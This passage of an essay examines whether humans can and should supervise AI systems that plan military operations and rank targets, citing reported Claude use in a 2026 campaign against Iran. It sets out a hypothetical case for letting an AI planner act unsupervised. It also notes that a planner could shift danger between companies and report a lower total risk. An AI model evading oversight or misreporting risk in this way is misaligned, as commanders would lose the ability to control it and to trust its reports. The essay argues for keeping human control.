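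Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. In CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, retired admiral Mark Montgomery estimated that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day (an average of one every 86 seconds) and striking most of them, with a human still in the loop.

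Officers may have had more than 86 seconds for each decision. If 50 teams had shared the work, each could have spent 72 minutes on a target, and planners may have studied some of the sites for years. The pace may also have slowed. Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The estimate doesn't include the number of reviewers or the time they spent on each target, so it can't show whether anyone had time to check.

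A source familiar with Claude's military uses told CBS News that its main task was to sift and summarise intelligence reports, and that people still ran the targeting process. A summary can still determine a targeting decision if it leaves out the only report that a building has changed hands. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to control decisions that rely on AI, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

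On 28 February, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. CBS News reported that the United States was probably responsible, but couldn't verify whether anyone had used Claude in the strike. Central Command used Claude widely in the campaign, but that doesn't show that Claude proposed the school as a target. If it did, an inquiry would have to ask what the reviewers knew about the building and how long they had to find out. If AI played no part, the strike was a failure of human targeting and doesn't prove that people can't supervise AI.

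### From targets to plans

All of this field evidence concerns targeting. Supervisors clearly have more time to review plans, since a headquarters may have days to examine each one and approves a few plans rather than hundreds of strikes. This advantage may not last, because a staff that saves three hours on mission analysis can use them to check the work or to attack sooner.

Plans are also harder to check. A recent photograph or a phone call may show whether a building is a school, but nobody can look up whether an army will lose fewer soldiers by retreating along the northern road. Much operational planning resembles the harder rounds of the aircraft experiments, in which the picture hid a feature and nobody could tell whether the advice was right. For that reason, Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds.

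More time therefore helps a staff check the fuel and the bridges, but not test a forecast of how the enemy will react. Two extra days may only make the staff more confident in the forecast. The results from targeting and flight simulators probably apply to the parts of a plan that people can check. For the other parts, even a fully attentive supervisor has little to compare the machine's judgment with.

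### Which remedies work?

Skitka tested whether adding a second person helps, using 144 students who flew either alone or in pairs. The second member of each pair helped watch the instruments while also doing multiplication problems. Pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as people flying alone. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference, and neither did training people that they must verify.

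An independent review team could do better if it had its own sources of information, no other duties and a reason to find faults. Skitka's pairs had none of these, so the result is stronger evidence against requiring a second signature than against independent review. Such a team would also need an institution to support it. Kane and Chaudhry point out that Trump's June memorandum made assurance, meaning checks that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but didn't assign the work to an office or direct any money to it.

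Rival plans give the commander something to compare. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think about a problem before they consult the machine. A short delay may not be enough. The War College discouraged its team from using AI at the outset, and the team still fixed on the first plan it received. Planners would probably be better protected if they finished a plan of their own first. People in the aircraft experiments, who committed to an answer before they saw any advice, followed wrong advice much less often than the students in the flight simulator did. The tasks are too different for a fair test, but the result fits the idea that having one's own answer helps.

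French and Lindsay suggest using AI to generate options and leaving the choice to people. This can broaden what a commander considers, but only if the options don't all leave out the same thing. Wilcox and Metcalf describe an exercise in which student strategists drafted a US response to a Chinese cyberattack, and neither they nor the AI mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such systems can't deal with the unprecedented, which is too much to infer from one exercise in 2025. But the exercise does suggest that a rival plan should come from people, or at least from a different model with different information.

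A commander could also approve each phase of a campaign separately. No experiment here tests this directly, but the failure of the "Verify" label suggests that another request for approval achieves little unless the supervisor has something new to look at, such as the results of a completed phase. If the planner forecast 36 deaths in the first group at the river and 60 soldiers died, the commander has good reason to doubt its forecast for the advance inland. But a pause gives the enemy time to recover, and an army halfway across a river can't easily go back. Approval should therefore come before each step that the army can't reverse, even if those steps don't match the phases in the plan.

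Limits fixed in advance apply whether or not anyone is paying attention. Software could block any order that left a brigade with only one way out, unless a named officer gave a written reason for an exception. That rule would have caught the plan to withdraw over a single bridge. But limits cover only the dangers that people thought of when setting them, and the software enforces a badly chosen limit as strictly as a good one, as the choice of a confidence level shows. Officers under pressure may also make exceptions so often that the limit no longer restrains the system.

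Training has the best experimental support, though its effect is partial. People whom Skitka's team taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those given ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners, as part of their training, to make AI models fail so that they see the weaknesses for themselves. The Pentagon's AI strategy makes this harder because it requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, so an officer who has spent a year learning where one model goes wrong may have to start again with the next.

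Officers also need to practise without the system. French and Lindsay warn of deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of use, and are most concerned about ethical skill. They argue that officers acquire good judgment by making hard decisions repeatedly, and that those who only watch a machine decide will become worse at making them and less willing to challenge the machine. Small Wars Journal predicts the opposite, that staffs freed from routine work will have more time for creative and ethical judgment. Neither source presents measurements of officers' skills before and after they began to use AI.

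Loss of planning skill would undermine most of the other remedies, because reviewing a plan or writing a rival one takes people who know how to plan. A commander whose staff can't produce its own plan in time can't really refuse the machine's, even if she has the formal authority to do so. The risk is greatest if an army sees two people do the work of 14 and cuts the other 12 posts.

An army could test how well its officers can supervise a planning system. Every year, it could have staffs write plans without the system and ask judges to grade them blind, as in the CADET test. It could also put known errors into the AI's plans during exercises and count how many the officers find. It should do both before it cuts the planning staff, because afterwards it may not have enough trained planners left to rebuild it.

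## Must a human supervise where people may be killed, even if the AI plans better?

Suppose an army ran those tests for several years and found that judges preferred the AI's plans to its officers' plans without knowing who had written them, and that the AI's plans did worse in simulated battles when generals changed them. The army would then have to decide whether to keep supervising an AI that did better without supervision.

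### The argument from performance

No publicly known system has such a record. If one did, the argument for lifting supervision would be short:

1. Commanders must not cause deaths that they could avoid without harming the mission.
2. The AI's plans cause fewer deaths than human plans and are just as likely to succeed.
3. When people change the AI's plans, more people die on average.
4. Commanders should therefore let the AI's plans take effect without human changes.

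For example, operations might result in an average of 60 deaths each when human staff plan them, 45 when the AI plans them, and 48 when generals revise the AI's plans. Over 100 operations, the revisions would lead to 300 more deaths.

The philosopher Bradley Strawser defends the duty to avoid needless deaths. In 2010 he proposed a principle of unnecessary risk to argue for remotely piloted aircraft. Roughly, anyone who orders another person to achieve something good must choose a method that doesn't needlessly expose that person to lethal danger. Simpson thinks commanders must follow a machine's plan once their military knows it is better, and may not trade better results for "softer" values, such as being able to explain a decision. If a general rejects the better plan for one she understands, her soldiers suffer the worse results.

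In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula, a retired lieutenant general of the US Air Force, gives several reasons why autonomous weapons could reduce deaths, and some also apply to an AI that plans operations. Lack of sleep, hunger and stress don't distort software's choices. He also expects the side that finds and strikes targets faster to end the war sooner, which would save lives on both sides. These are predictions about well-designed systems, and he reports no tests of them.

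Simpson also compares the commander's remaining role to that of a doctor whose AI diagnoses patients better than doctors can. The doctor would only have to check that the system suited the case and then adopt its recommendation. A general would similarly check that the planner suited the campaign and then accept its plan. Simpson assumes she would still issue the order, and doubts that any commander would let a machine do so. But if she ought to agree every time, a supporter of the unsupervised planner can argue that waiting for her signature only wastes time.

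### Could an army know that the AI was better?

Strawser's principle doesn't require a safer method if that method violates the demands of justice or makes the world worse. So even if unsupervised planning spares soldiers, the principle doesn't require it when it wrongs somebody or makes a wider war more likely. The principle also concerns danger to the people who receive the order, so a general can't use it to decide how to weigh their lives against those of civilians.

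Simpson's version applies only when the military knows that the AI's plan is better. This is hard to establish because, as Simpson points out, nobody can observe the results of a rejected plan. If a commander follows the AI's plan and loses 45 soldiers, she will never find out whether 60 or 30 would have died under her staff's plan.

An army could get around this problem for supply convoys by using the AI's routes on some days and human routes on others, then comparing the average results, but campaigns are too rare for this comparison. Suppose human plans fail 30% of the time and the AI's plans fail 20% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, an army would need about 290 campaigns planned by each method to detect the difference reliably.

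Exercises can't fully replace those campaigns because, as Simpson notes, an army can't train against its actual enemy. The enemy also changes its tactics and equipment during the war, so a planner with an excellent record in spring may do badly by autumn.

A supporter of the AI can fairly reply that nobody has proved that human generals plan better. Armies promote them on the evidence of exercises and a few battles, and nobody knows how their rejected plans would have turned out either. The lack of proof is therefore no reason to prefer the human plan, but it is a reason to keep the power to change whichever plan the army adopts, since that plan may be wrong.

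The claim that human changes cause more deaths has a different weakness, because an average can hide a rare disaster. Suppose a general's changes cause three extra deaths in each of 99 operations, or 297 in all, but in the hundredth she stops a plan that would have killed 600 soldiers at a damaged bridge. Her supervision saves 303 lives overall. A trial of 50 operations would have a 60% chance of including no such disaster, in which case the army would conclude that supervision increased deaths.

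Even if a general's revisions do more harm than good, the army could forbid her to rewrite the AI's plans but still let her reject or halt them. That would avoid most of the 297 deaths, and it would still prevent the 600 if she recognised the danger. The performance argument therefore supports restricting how people intervene much better than it supports making intervention impossible. To justify going that far, an army would have to show that halting plans caused more deaths than it prevented. Halts would be rare, so this evidence would take the longest to collect.

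### Does machine planning violate dignity?

Some objections don't depend on how well the AI performs. The debate over autonomous weapons is deeply polarised, but according to *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, its participants agree that human dignity, international humanitarian law and international stability matter. Peter Asaro, who wants a ban on these weapons, appealed to dignity in 2012 when he wrote that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life".

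Leonard Kahn tests this position in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022). He understands dignity as the high moral standing people have because of certain valuable features, especially their ability to govern themselves by their own values. In his view, treating people as if they lacked these features violates their dignity.

One argument for a ban is that machines can't reliably tell civilians from combatants. Civilians have chosen not to fight, and using a weapon that doesn't distinguish them from combatants disregards that choice. Kahn accepts this as an objection to the fairly primitive machines of 2022. But he imagines an officer in a just war who has to capture a position. The only soldiers available will probably attack civilians, while some highly advanced autonomous weapons very probably won't. Kahn thinks the officer may use the machines, and must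 use them if capturing the position would also prevent large-scale abuse of other civilians. He reaches the same conclusion when a well-behaved company of soldiers is available, provided that the machines are even better at sparing civilians and nothing else counts against using them.

Another argument is that killing people by machine shows contempt for them, however accurate the machine is. Greg Reichberg and Henrik Syse, whom Kahn quotes, compare it to killing animals on an automated conveyor belt. Kahn grants the point for the sake of argument but answers that some violations of dignity are much graver than others. Torture and slavery attack people's basic ability to direct their own lives, and he thinks that passing up a chance to protect civilians probably belongs with them. He considers contempt for enemy soldiers a lesser wrong, because contempt alone doesn't take that ability away,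 and concludes that the officer should still use the machines.

Leonard Kahn admits that he asserts this order of priority "rather dogmatically", and it is the weakest step in his argument. If the priority is almost absolute, a machine that cut expected civilian deaths from 10 to 9.9 would justify any amount of contempt for hundreds of enemy soldiers. His conclusion is more convincing when the machine's advantage is large. He wrote in July 2022 that autonomous weapons could be expected to consistently outperform well-trained, conscientious soldiers in few if any settings.

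Whether these objections apply to a planner depends on what the people who carry out its plans can still decide. Infantry soldiers who enter a trench see the people in it and can hold their fire or take prisoners, so a human still makes the decision that concerned Asaro. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates 20 kilometres away sees nobody. If the AI has chosen the coordinates, the time and the number of shells, the crew exercises very little judgment about the people who will die. The dignity objection therefore applies to a plan for long-range bombardment almost as much as to an autonomous weapon, but much less to a plan that leaves soldiers real discretion.

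### Acting for the right reasons

Strawser also helped write one of the best-known objections to autonomous weapons, even though his principle supports the case for using them. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) begin with the view that no list of rules can capture good moral judgment. Two situations may match on every point a rule mentions and still call for different actions. A machine that follows rules would therefore make moral mistakes, no matter how fast it is.

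This objection has weakened since 2015. A language model learns to make judgments from examples, much as people often do, rather than from rules someone has written out. It might therefore learn to recognise morally important details that no one could list. Its reliability at this has to be tested, and Drinkall's simulations, in which models sometimes chose civilian targets, suggest that the models of 2025 were not reliable.

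Purves and his colleagues also object that an autonomous weapon can't act for moral reasons, even when it does what morality requires. This objection would hold even if the weapon performed perfectly in tests. They imagine a racist who enlists because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but who kills only lawful targets in battle. His actions look the same as a good soldier's, yet most people find something wrong with sending him. A soldier who was unmoved by moral reasons would also be troubling, and Purves and his colleagues argue that an autonomous weapon resembles this second soldier. They think the objection could be outweighed if the machines made far fewer moral and practical mistakes than people.

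When people do the fighting, they can act for their own moral reasons. A soldier may attack a hill to protect the village behind it, even if the AI chose the hill because it raised a score. That answers the objection as it applies to the attack, but not as it applies to choosing the soldier's battalion over another. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) count decisions about "how benefits and burdens are distributed" among the morally important ones that people may hand over to machines. Assigning battalions to hills is such a decision, so the objection applies to it even if a person fires every shot.

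But a fair choice need not come from something that acts for moral reasons. A lottery has no reasons, yet soldiers may accept one because the people who set it up had good reasons for using it. A general who adopted an AI planner because it saved lives would also have a good reason. The comparison works as long as she understands the planner. She can easily explain how a lottery will treat each battalion, but perhaps nobody can explain how a large neural network will treat one that has just lost its commander and half its radios.

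### Practical wisdom

Two papers from 2026 base the case for human judgment on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires and respond well. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that people with practical wisdom notice things that no procedure covers. A targeting system may correctly identify some men as lawful targets but miss a reason for letting them go.

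Wood and Rebera think machines can't share this ability, because if anyone could put it into code, somebody probably would have. But as they explain elsewhere in the paper, machine-learning systems form part of their own programs from data, so a system could in principle learn something that nobody knew how to code. Their argument about opacity is stronger. If nobody can see how a system gets from its data to its output, nobody can list the mistakes it might make and forbid them beforehand. If such a system only flags threats and wrongly flags an unarmed man, a guard can look at the video and do nothing, but if it also controls a gun, the same error may kill the man.

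Deptula gives a good example of practical wisdom, although he uses it to argue for autonomous weapons. When he commanded the force that patrolled the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, the Iraqi army put air-defence weapons next to sites that the law of war protected. He could not lawfully destroy the weapons with explosives, so he had aircraft hit them with inert bombs. Deptula expects AI to improve on such methods. An AI planner with inert bombs in its list of weapons might well suggest them, but a person first had to think of using them this way.

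In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026), Ringquist and Thompson worry more about the deskilling of officers, which French and Lindsay also feared. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, start from Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just acts. Deferring to a machine is a habit too, so it can weaken a staff's moral judgment even if the machine recommends better decisions than the staff would have made. They also think an officer who routinely ignores a useful tool lacks prudence, so they want headquarters to keep using AI to inform commanders' decisions.

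Soldiers may die for the sake of this moral education. If the AI's plan would save 15 soldiers at a river crossing, a general can't justify rejecting it by saying she needs practice. Exercises can provide much of the practice without killing anyone. They can't reproduce the experience of being answerable for real deaths, but that is a reason to let commanders make real decisions where a weaker plan would do little harm.

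The AI planner may not be the main cause of ethical deskilling. In *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations*, Lucas, Syse and colleagues (2023) summarise Sigurd Hovd's argument that institutions are the most likely source, because military virtues depend on professional roles and institutions. An army that promoted officers for approving plans quickly would damage their judgment no matter how good its software was.

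### Would a supervised army lose?

Even someone who accepts these objections may think that acting on them would put an army at too great a disadvantage. Deptula argues that the United States is counting on making decisions faster than any adversary, that Russia and China are well advanced in the same technology, and that opting out would mean defeat by countries with radically different values. He compares giving up autonomous weapons to giving up modern combat aircraft. If a country's people would suffer terribly under occupation, then losing a war because approvals were slow is also a moral failure.

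This argument is serious, but it mostly concerns weapons that have seconds to act. Deptula's examples include the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which has a fully autonomous mode for shooting down incoming rockets. Operational plans usually depend on how fast trucks can move. If a brigade needs 40 hours to reach a river, a two-hour review adds 5% to that time, and the drivers can load fuel during the review. The delay matters more when plans change often. An army that revised its plan ten times a day would spend 20 hours a day on two-hour reviews. It would have to let the planner make some changes alone, within limits, but it could keep the power to stop the planner. Deptula doesn't ask armies to give up that power, and he writes that designers can build suitable levels of human oversight into autonomous weapons.

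Competition can also leave both sides worse off. Suppose two equal armies each have a 50% chance of winning. If only one removes human supervision from its AI planner, its chance rises to 60%. If both do, the chances return to 50%, but neither army can stop its planner. Each has a reason to remove supervision whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did.

Deptula expects rivals to break any agreement, and cites Russia's conduct in Ukraine. He puts more trust in deterrence and in confidence-building measures, such as careful testing that other countries can see. AI planners are even harder to cover by treaty than weapons, because an inspector who saw a human approval step one day couldn't tell whether the army had switched it off the next.

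Deptula concedes that autonomous weapons could lead to an arms race or make a crisis less stable. He worries that an enemy with a large lead might think it could win with a quick offensive. But an army whose AI planner can launch an attack within minutes gives its rival the same worry, and therefore a reason to strike first.

Two planners could also start a battle that neither government wanted. For example, one side's planner might move a reserve division forward as a precaution. The other side's planner might treat this as a sign of attack and send artillery to the border. If the first planner then detects the guns and estimates a 70% chance that they will fire, it might order a strike on them before they do. Each step would be a reasonable response to the one before, so testing either planner on its own might reveal no fault. Something like this happened to the US stock market on 6 May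 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped drive share prices down by several per cent within minutes. Prices soon began to recover after an automatic rule stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds, but there is no equivalent of an exchange that can stop two opposing armies at once.

A government that can't stop its own planner would also find it hard to end a war. It couldn't credibly offer a ceasefire at noon if its forces might still be attacking at one. The enemy would have to keep fighting, and soldiers on both sides would die after their governments had agreed to peace. This is a military reason for keeping control, and it would apply even if every order the planner gave was better than a general's.

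### From supply runs to lost communications

Wood and Rebera suggest treating human judgment as a finite resource. A commander who approves 200 fuel deliveries before lunch may have little attention left for the order that sends a battalion over a river. The objections above also differ in strength from one operation to another, so a sensible army would not supervise everything in the same way. This is one arrangement that the arguments support:

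| Case | Before it starts | Once it is under way |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies on uncrewed vehicles | Limits on roads, speed and cargo | No approval, but someone can stop the vehicles |
| Uncrewed forces fighting at sea | Approval of the first attack; limits on areas and targets | Veto |
| Own soldiers exposed | Approval of each unit's role | Approval of any change that raises a unit's risk; veto over the rest |
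| Enemy combatants present | Approval of the operation | Veto, and troops can halt fire at once |
| Civilians present | Approval of every attack expected to harm them | Approval of each new attack; a person or the system can cancel |
| Communications lost during an attack | Limits on what the planner may continue | Officers on the spot take command |

When uncrewed vehicles carry supplies along an empty desert road, a supporter of the performance argument would require only limits on the AI, and people who object on grounds of dignity would have little reason to disagree. An army could also test whether the AI did better by running hundreds of deliveries a month. It should still be able to stop the vehicles, because a truck with damaged sensors might drive into a refugee column. Ringquist and Thompson point out that sand, hail or extreme heat can cause such damage. A commander should also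 decide which brigade gets the last of the ammunition, since that choice puts soldiers in danger.

**Uncrewed forces fighting at sea.** If uncrewed boats fight other uncrewed boats, no one is killed in a way that violates their dignity, and decisions may have to be fast. There is also a precedent for treating equipment differently from people. Richard Dean writes in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* that fully autonomous weapons were long either defensive or aimed at things such as radars, although he notes reports that autonomous drones have since attacked people. Deptula's argument would support letting the AI planner direct such a battle within set limits. Anyone worried about escalation would demand that a human approve the first shot, because sinking an empty boat can still start a war. The limits should also forbid attacks on any vessel that may have a crew,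 because a fishing boat with its radio switched off can look uncrewed on radar.

A planner might put its own side's soldiers at risk by sending engineers across a mountain pass in winter, where the main dangers are cold and avalanches. Strawser's principle favours the safest route, whether a person or a machine finds it. Purves and his co-authors could object even to the safest plan if a machine alone decided who took the risk, and the soldiers may have their own claim to a human decision. There is usually time for a person to decide, since the engineers need hours to pack. Once the commander had approved the plan, the planner could make changes that lowered every unit's forecast risk, while an officer watched and could veto them. It would need approval to raise any unit's risk above the level the commander had accepted. Otherwise it could shift danger from one company to another and report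 a lower total risk.

When enemy combatants are present, the law lets an army attack them, so Deptula would probably be satisfied with limits and a human override. Asaro would want a person to make each decision to kill. Infantry can make those decisions themselves, so the commander need only approve the operation and watch how the planner adjusts it. If the planner is directing artillery, there may be nobody close enough to see that the defenders have raised a white flag. A person should then approve each bombardment of a position that holds people, unless the guns are answering fire that is killing soldiers at that moment. Even then, a forward observer must be able to stop the guns with one call.

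Where civilians are present, Leonard Kahn's reasoning could require an army to use the AI's plan if it protected them better than a human plan would, but that wouldn't rule out supervision. Civilians are safest when the AI searches for the least harmful attack and a person who knows about, say, a nearby school can still cancel it. As in the performance argument, the person's changes could make matters worse, so the army could let an officer cancel an attack on her own authority but require a second officer's agreement to replace it with one forecast to harm more civilians. If the attack would have stopped a massacre, cancelling it or delaying it by an hour could lead to more civilian deaths than the attack itself, so commanders should approve plans for such emergencies in advance.

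Enemy jamming may cut off headquarters when a brigade is halfway across a river. If every order needed the general's approval, the soldiers would be left sitting in their boats under fire. The brigade's officers can still make decisions, because they can see the far bank and know the commander's intent, although supporters of unsupervised planning could reasonably say that the AI should take over at this point. If a copy of the planner is still working on the brigade's own computers, it can advise the officers.

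Uncrewed forces have no officers present, and Wood and Rebera warn that when a system is out of its operator's range, there may be no one who can halt a mistaken attack. The commander therefore has to decide beforehand what the system may do alone. She could let it defend itself, finish a task she has already approved, or withdraw, but forbid it to choose new targets or enter a new area. These limits would sacrifice some opportunities, but giving the planner more authority when contact is lost would be worse, because the enemy could then remove human supervision by jamming the signal, and an impatient officer on the planner's own side could do so by unplugging a cable.
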